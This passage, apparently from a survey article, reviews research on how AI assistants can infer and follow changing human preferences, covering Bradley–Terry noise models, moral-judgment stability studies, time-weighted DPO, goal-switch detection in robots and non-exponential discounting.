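| 0.5 | Step 1 |

If the gardener's actions always reveal the goal, the assistant earns 1 point per step and never plants the border. If the actions match the goal 70 percent of the time, the assistant never plants the border when $q = 0$ but plants it at step 1 when $q = 0.5$. These results follow the same pattern as Mayer's.

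Removing a transition could also help by keeping a person who wanders at random close to the goal. Each time the goal moved, the robot would have a reason to remove another transition. But a person who always heads for the goal would need those transitions. Either way, a designer can't count on a changeable goal to make an agent cautious, because open options are valuable to an agent only if it expects to find out which one to use.

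### Noticing that a cook has changed recipes

In *I've Changed My Mind*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) built a kitchen robot for people who switch recipes without saying so. The person and the robot take turns. The robot has a list of 30 recipes and a bank of action sequences for making them.

To detect a switch, the robot tracks up to three subsets of the person's past actions, each of which could belong to a single recipe. It adds every new action to all of them. If at least one subset still fits a recipe, the robot assumes the person hasn't switched. Otherwise, it concludes that they have. The robot can therefore detect a switch when a person making a salad picks up chocolate, but not when they perform a step that the old and new recipes share.

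The robot then decides which past actions still matter. It clears the list of its own relevant actions and ranks the person's actions by how commonly they appear across the recipes. It drops the least common ones first, until the remaining actions and the latest one could all belong to a single recipe. For example, if the person switches from salad to stew, the robot may still count chopping vegetables as relevant. Nobody can repeat an action in this setup, so a robot that forgot the chopping would wait for it indefinitely.

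After that, the robot looks three actions ahead and favors actions that help with many of the recipes that are still possible. It therefore tends to do the steps that recipes share and leave the person the steps that distinguish one recipe from another. The robot works toward the recipe it currently believes the person wants and doesn't plan for another switch, so it is closest to a change-ignoring planner with the current-reward objective. But its preference for shared steps should reduce waste if the person does switch. Ghose and colleagues give the example of a building site where rain stops the bricklaying. The water and buckets that a robot has already fetched are still useful indoors, but more mortar would not be.

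The simulations covered all 870 ordered pairs of recipes with three kinds of person: one who never switches recipes, one who switches once, and one who switches once and makes a mistake at 10 percent of steps. Without mistakes, a session took 28.7 steps on average. The main competing method was Jain and Argall's recursive Bayesian method, which allows for a change of goal and then applies Bayes' rule to the latest action, as the assistant with the seed packets does. The other two competing methods assumed a fixed goal.

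When the person switched goals, the new robot stopped making wrong guesses earlier than the three robots it was compared with, and it needed few extra steps to finish. When the person never switched, it and the Bayesian robot both made their last wrong guess about halfway through. The two robots also choose their actions differently, and the Bayesian one doesn't try to get the person to reveal their goal. So the comparison doesn't show how much of the new robot's advantage comes from detecting switches and how much from acting in ways that reveal them.

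In a demonstration with a physical robot, one of the researchers began making a berry smoothie, then switched to a fruit parfait. The new version of the robot detected the switch when the yogurt went into a glass instead of the blender. The Bayesian version didn't detect it until the last step.

Ghose and colleagues' robot needs a complete list of goals in advance. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement for a robot arm that a person steers by hand. A language model reads a description of the scene and proposes likely goals, such as opening the oven. The system weights each proposal by how well the person's steering fits it, and blends its own motion with theirs. If no proposal fits, it returns full control to the person. The language model proposes new goals as the scene changes, so the list changes along with the person's probable goal.

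In a study, 12 participants spent less time steering and were more satisfied than with earlier methods. The robot helps with whichever goal looks most likely at the moment, which again resembles optimizing the current-reward objective.

Many of the goal changes that Fu and colleagues describe, though, are steps toward a wish that stays the same. After someone opens the oven, the next goal may be to put food in it, but the person has wanted the same snack all along. These changes also aren't exogenous, since the robot makes the next goal come sooner by helping to open the oven. In a DR-MDP, a modeler would record the open oven in the state $s$ and leave $\theta$ as it was, but would record a change in $\theta$ when the cook gives up a smoothie for a parfait.

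## Telling a change of wishes from noise in human judgments

The assistant that watched the gardener pick seed packets knew how often a packet fails to match the goal and how often the goal changes, but a designer usually knows neither. Every objective depends on which reward function the person held at which time. The designer has only a record of choices, which doesn't show why someone picked vegetables on Wednesday and flowers on Saturday.

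### Three explanations of a reversed choice

The person may simply have slipped. Many methods that learn rewards from comparisons assume a fixed reward function $R$ and some random error. They use the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person chooses option $a$ over option $b$ with probability

$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[R(a) - R(b)]\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the person chooses the better option. They choose each of two equally good options 50 percent of the time, and as the gap between the options grows, they choose the worse one less often. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) treats this kind of error as the natural explanation for inconsistent answers in economics experiments.

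Alternatively, the person's reward function may have changed. The formula stays the same, but the reward function now depends on the state of mind at step $t$:

$$P_t(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[R_{\theta_t}(a) - R_{\theta_t}(b)]\big).$$

Or the person may value everything as before but discount the future in a way that isn't exponential. If $k_a$ and $k_b$ are the delays until $a$ and $b$ arrive, and $d$ gives the weight for each delay, then

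$$P_t(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[d(k_a)R(a) - d(k_b)R(b)]\big).$$

As time passes, both delays shrink and the preference can flip. A DR-MDP would represent this flip, too, as a change of reward function, but a designer who knows $R$ and $d$ can predict it exactly.

Suppose an assistant asks the gardener twice a day, from Wednesday to Saturday, whether they want flowers on Saturday or vegetables on Sunday. The gardener says vegetables all six times through Friday and flowers both times on Saturday. Suppose also that, under each explanation, the gardener names the option they currently favor 80 percent of the time. For the discounting explanation, suppose the flowers are worth 2 and the vegetables 3, and the gardener gives full weight to what comes today and half weight to what comes on any later day. The vegetables then lead by 1.5 to 1 through Friday, and the flowers lead by 2 to 1.5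 on Saturday.

| Explanation | Probability of the eight answers | What the assistant brings this weekend | What it plants for next month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | $0.8^6 \times 0.2^2 \approx 0.010$ | Vegetables | Vegetables |
| Changed reward | $0.8^8 \approx 0.168$ | Flowers | Flowers |
| Discounting | $0.8^8 \approx 0.168$ | Depends on the objective | Vegetables |

If discounting is the explanation, the initial-reward and real-time objectives both wait for the vegetables, while the current-reward objective brings flowers on Saturday.

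The gardener's answers are 16 times as likely under a change of wishes as under random error. Error can still be the better explanation if the assistant had good reason to think a change that night was very unlikely. The answers are equally likely under a change and under discounting. To tell these two apart, the assistant can ask on Saturday about the following weekend. A gardener who has come to prefer flowers will probably choose flowers again, and one who is only impatient will probably go back to vegetables. This test isn't possible when a rater compares two chatbot responses, because the rater gets both at once.

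One kind of mistake can also lose more points than the other. After two steps of work on the greenhouse, finishing is worth up to 6 points and switching to flowers up to 2, so an assistant with the real-time objective should finish unless the probability of a change is above 75 percent. Leaving discounting aside, if the evidence favors a change by 16 to 1, the assistant should give up the greenhouse only if it had put the probability of a change at about 16 percent or more before seeing the evidence.

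### How often people reverse themselves

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) found in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* that people changed their answers to controversial moral scenarios about 10 to 18 percent of the time, but their studies were small. For *Moral Change or Noise?*, researchers at Duke and Carnegie Mellon recruited 1,410 people and analyzed data from the 404 who passed the attention checks and completed at least three of five sessions. Consecutive sessions were about 45 hours apart on average, and people who finished all five took a little over eight days.

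In each session, participants saw 60 pairs of hypothetical patients and chose who should get the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including life years gained, time on the waiting list, number of dependents and past violent crimes. Each session repeated six pairs twice, with the layout shuffled so that people wouldn't recognize them.

On average, participants changed their answers to these repeated pairs 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair. They changed their answers least often when seven features favored one patient and only one favored the other. They did so more often when they found the pair difficult, weighed more features, or took longer to answer, though the effect was weaker for response time.

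The link between difficulty and reversals, at least, doesn't support the researchers' inference that the reversals are more than random noise, because a person with fixed values would show the same link. The researchers measure difficulty by how close the two patients' scores are in a Bradley–Terry model, and random error in that model already produces more reversals when the scores are close. With $\beta = 1$, a gap of 1.4 points gives a reversal about 20 percent of the time, and a gap of 0.2 gives one 45 percent of the time.

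Changes in how people decide are a better sign that something other than error is going on. The researchers fitted a separate statistical model to each participant's answers in each session, and compared the models' predictions on 10,000 random pairs. Agreement between two sessions' models fell as the time between the sessions grew, though the correlation was weak, at −0.12. (Models fitted to only 60 answers will disagree somewhat even about a person who never changes, so the evidence lies in the decline.)

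The researchers then divided participants at the median, both by how steady their answers were and by how steady their fitted models were:

| Answers | Fitted models | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | 147 | They relied more and more on their most important feature |
| Steady | Shifting | 49 | The same, but they started out weighing more features |
| Unsteady | Steady | 55 | They weighed many features throughout, with little change |
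| Unsteady | Shifting | 153 | They weighed the most features and kept changing how much each one counted |

The narrowing in the first two groups was modest, with correlations of −0.23 and −0.19 between session number and the spread of weight across features. In the last group, the correlation between session number and total shift was 0.74, but some positive correlation is to be expected because total shift adds up squared changes from one session to the next and can never fall. People in this group also answered faster than those with unsteady answers and steady models, which fits carelessness at least as well as moral change.

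All this made people harder to predict. Neural networks trained on one participant's answers at a time had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the group that was unsteady on both measures than for the group that was steady on both. A GPT-2 language model trained on everyone's answers together showed a difference of only 5 points, but it made more errors than the individual networks in every group.

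Predictions also got worse with time. In the group that was unsteady on both measures, networks trained on session 1, 3 or 4 made significantly more errors the further the questions were from their training data, and the trend for session 2 just missed significance. The increase was small. For networks trained on session 1, error rose by at most about 3 percentage points with each tenfold increase in the number of questions since training. Most of this group's extra error was there from the start, which looks more like noise than drift. A week is a short time for anyone's values to change, though, and the participants were laypeople judging invented patients.

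The researchers want AI systems to follow changes in a person's wishes that come from reflection or new values, and to ignore those that come from fatigue or wandering attention. Either kind of cause could lead a person to use fewer features in their judgments. Someone whose answers stay unsteady may not have formed a view yet, in which case the system should keep asking. Or they may think each case deserves its own complicated judgment, in which case the system could follow their current answers and point out the inconsistencies.

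The researchers conclude that choices alone can't show which of these is happening, and that systems also need people's reasons. Their data suggest that those reasons won't be simple to use. Participants who finished all five sessions also rated how much each feature had influenced them, and those with the steadiest answers tended to report being influenced by more features than their choices reflected.

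### Giving recent choices more weight

A designer can skip the diagnosis and let old choices fade. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, do this for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on people's comparisons without first learning a separate reward model. They start from the changed-reward formula and estimate the reward function $r$ at the present time $T$ by minimizing

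$$\sum_i -\gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\log \sigma\big(r(x_i,a_i,T) - r(x_i,a_i',T)\big).$$

In comparison $i$, made at time $t_i$, someone preferred answer $a_i$ to answer $a_i'$ for the prompt $x_i$. The newest comparisons have a weight of 1, and each step further back multiplies the weight by $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1. NS-DPO replaces the reward $r$ with a quantity computed from the language model's own probabilities, so minimizing the weighted sum trains the model directly.

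For the gardener's eight answers, this gives the two flower answers a combined weight of $1+\gamma$ and the six vegetable answers a combined weight of $\gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^7$. The estimate favors flowers if $\gamma$ is below about 0.74 and vegetables if it is higher. Whoever sets $\gamma$ therefore decides, before seeing any answers, whether to treat the flower answers as a change of wishes or as errors.

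The weighting also assumes that the latest wishes are the ones to serve. Son and colleagues acknowledge this, comparing their method to Carroll and colleagues' privileged-reward objective, with the present as the privileged moment. They also compare it to the initial-reward objective, because the finished model stays fixed while its users keep changing. Parfit's young Russian, who feared what he would want in middle age, would prefer weights that favor earlier wishes. And if different people supplied the comparisons in different years, the drift may not reflect a change in any one person's wishes.

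In their theoretical analysis, Son and colleagues set

$$\gamma = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{B_T}{dT}},$$

where $B_T$ is a limit on how much preferences change in total over $T$ steps, and $d$ is the number of features in the model. So the designer needs a rough idea of the amount of change before weighting the data that might reveal it. The guaranteed shortfall in reward then shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$ for $n$ comparisons, which means that halving it takes 16 times as much data. Standard methods for rewards that don't change need 4 times as much.

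The experiments on NS-DPO used artificial drift. In one, the preferences in the training data moved gradually from those of people in the United States to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO predicted the final preferences with more than 60 percent accuracy, against about 55 percent for methods that ignore time. In others, the preference labels came from one automated judge up to a certain step and from a different judge after it. When the switch came late and reversed most of the labels, NS-DPO's lead grew to up to 20 percentage points. Without drift, it did as well as ordinary DPO. Including the time of each comparison in the prompt hardly helped.

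These results probably overstate how well the method works a little, because for one of the datasets Son and colleagues set $\gamma$ with a formula that used the true time of the switch. With real data, finding that time is a large part of the problem.

Later methods handle reversals in different ways. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) deals with people whose standards drift while they score an agent's behavior in real time. It compares scores only within the same five-second window and ignores differences smaller than 5 percent of the scale. This removes the effect of the drift, but if the person really starts to want something else, comparisons from different windows will contradict each other.

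*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that an agent that never uses feedback on its own actions can make errors in proportion to the number of rounds, even if preferences switch only once. An agent that updates after its first error following each switch makes errors in proportion to the number of switches. The proof assumes that feedback always identifies the right action. If a gardener gave mistaken feedback 20 percent of the time, an agent that followed this rule would change course each time the feedback was mistaken.

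*PEARL* (2026) describes a method that explores more while preferences are changing. In one simulation, 75 percent of users changed their preferences over the first three rounds of training and then settled. All the methods did badly at first, but by the tenth round this method was 3.6 points ahead of one that didn't explore.

Language-model assistants also have trouble with preferences that users clearly no longer hold. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) reports assistants basing answers on things the user no longer cares about, such as planning a cruise or practicing Spanish. *HorizonBench* (2026) records when each simulated user expressed each preference over six months, which makes it possible to distinguish a model that never saw a preference from one that failed to update it. Both can grade the models because their designers know when each preference ended, but nobody has that record for a real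 user.

### What an impatient person's behavior can reveal

Skalse and Abate (2025) examine the discounting explanation in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*. They ask how much inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behavior, could reveal about a person who doesn't discount exponentially, given unlimited data.

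In Skalse and Abate's example, a person can buy a gym membership (a reward of $-1$), then exercise ($-16$), then enjoy the benefits ($30$). A reward $t$ steps away has a weight of $1/(1+t)$. At the start, the whole plan is worth $-1 - 8 + 10 = 1$, but after the purchase, exercising is worth $-16 + 15 = -1$. A person who sticks to the original plan buys the membership and exercises. Someone who plans without considering that their preferences will change buys it and goes home, and someone who foresees the change never buys it. The reward function is the same in all three cases, so the observer also has to assume something about how the person plans. Skalse and Abate don't try to settle which assumption fits people best.

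For each kind of planner, they make the probability of an action proportional to $e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$, where $Q(s,a)$ is what that planner thinks action $a$ is worth in state $s$. This extends the Bradley–Terry formula to any number of actions. Their Theorem 9 compares two ways of discounting that differ in how much weight they give the next step relative to the present one. In nearly every environment where episodes have to end, for each reward function there is another that produces exactly the same behavior in someone who discounts the first way but different behavior in someone who discounts the second way.

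Suppose a gardener gives rewards at the next step half the weight of rewards now, and usually declines to plant bulbs that would flower at the next step. Planting may be a slight nuisance, worth −1, for flowers the gardener doesn't care about. Or it may be hard work, worth −5, for flowers worth 8. The gardener values planting at −1 in both cases, since $-5 + 4 = -1$ in the second, and so declines equally often. An assistant with the real-time objective gives both steps full weight, so it should leave the bulbs alone in the first case and plant them in the second, where planting is worth $-5 + 8 = 3$ overall.

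So an assistant can correctly attribute a reversal to impatience, know exactly how impatient the gardener is, and still not know what to do. But the theorem is about behavior in one fixed environment, and an assistant can often also ask questions. In the weekend example, the vegetables scored half a point higher than the flowers in advance and half a point lower on the day. If the assistant knows the discount weights and $\beta$, only values of 3 for the vegetables and 2 for the flowers fit both differences.

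### Whether a snapshot is the right target

All three explanations assume that people have a reward function when they choose, and that the choice reveals it, however imperfectly. In *Constructive Alignment*, Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran dispute this. They argue that a person has several layers of preference at once, from passing wants and practical goals to commitments and values. These layers can conflict, and they change with age and circumstances. People also construct their preferences partly while answering. For example, they view a medical treatment more favorably when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. A reversed choice may therefore mean only that the wording made a different layer more prominent.

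On this view, aiming at what someone prefers at one moment is a mistake even if the measurement is perfect. Kanwal and Tran would have the system estimate the person's well-being over the whole period and pursue it within five constraints. It should avoid setting the layers against each other, and steer toward a course the person will endorse in retrospect. It shouldn't make their factual mistakes worse, and it should keep their options open when it is unsure what they want. It should also limit how far it shifts their preferences. If $\pi_0$ is a baseline policy and $D$ measures the distance between preference states, that last constraint is

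$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} D\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big) \le B,$$

together with a cap on each step. Under exogenous change, every policy passes.

A defender of snapshots can reply that this proposal relies on them too. The system can't observe well-being over a whole period, so it must estimate it from what the person says and does at particular moments. The test of endorsement uses the person's preferences at a later time $T$, which is also a snapshot, and Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the result depends on the choice of $T$. They also concede that the problem has no definite answer until someone decides which changes count as improvements, and that simpler models may be enough for systems with little influence on their users, which would cover exogenous change.

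This reply seems right about exogenous change, but it defends a series of dated snapshots better than a single one. If the wording of a question can change the answer, an assistant should ask in different ways and at different times before acting on a reversal. Frequent updating is also risky because continual preference learning can gradually overwrite a model's aligned behavior, as Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*. An assistant that keeps retraining on a gardener's changing tastes might therefore also lose its safety training.
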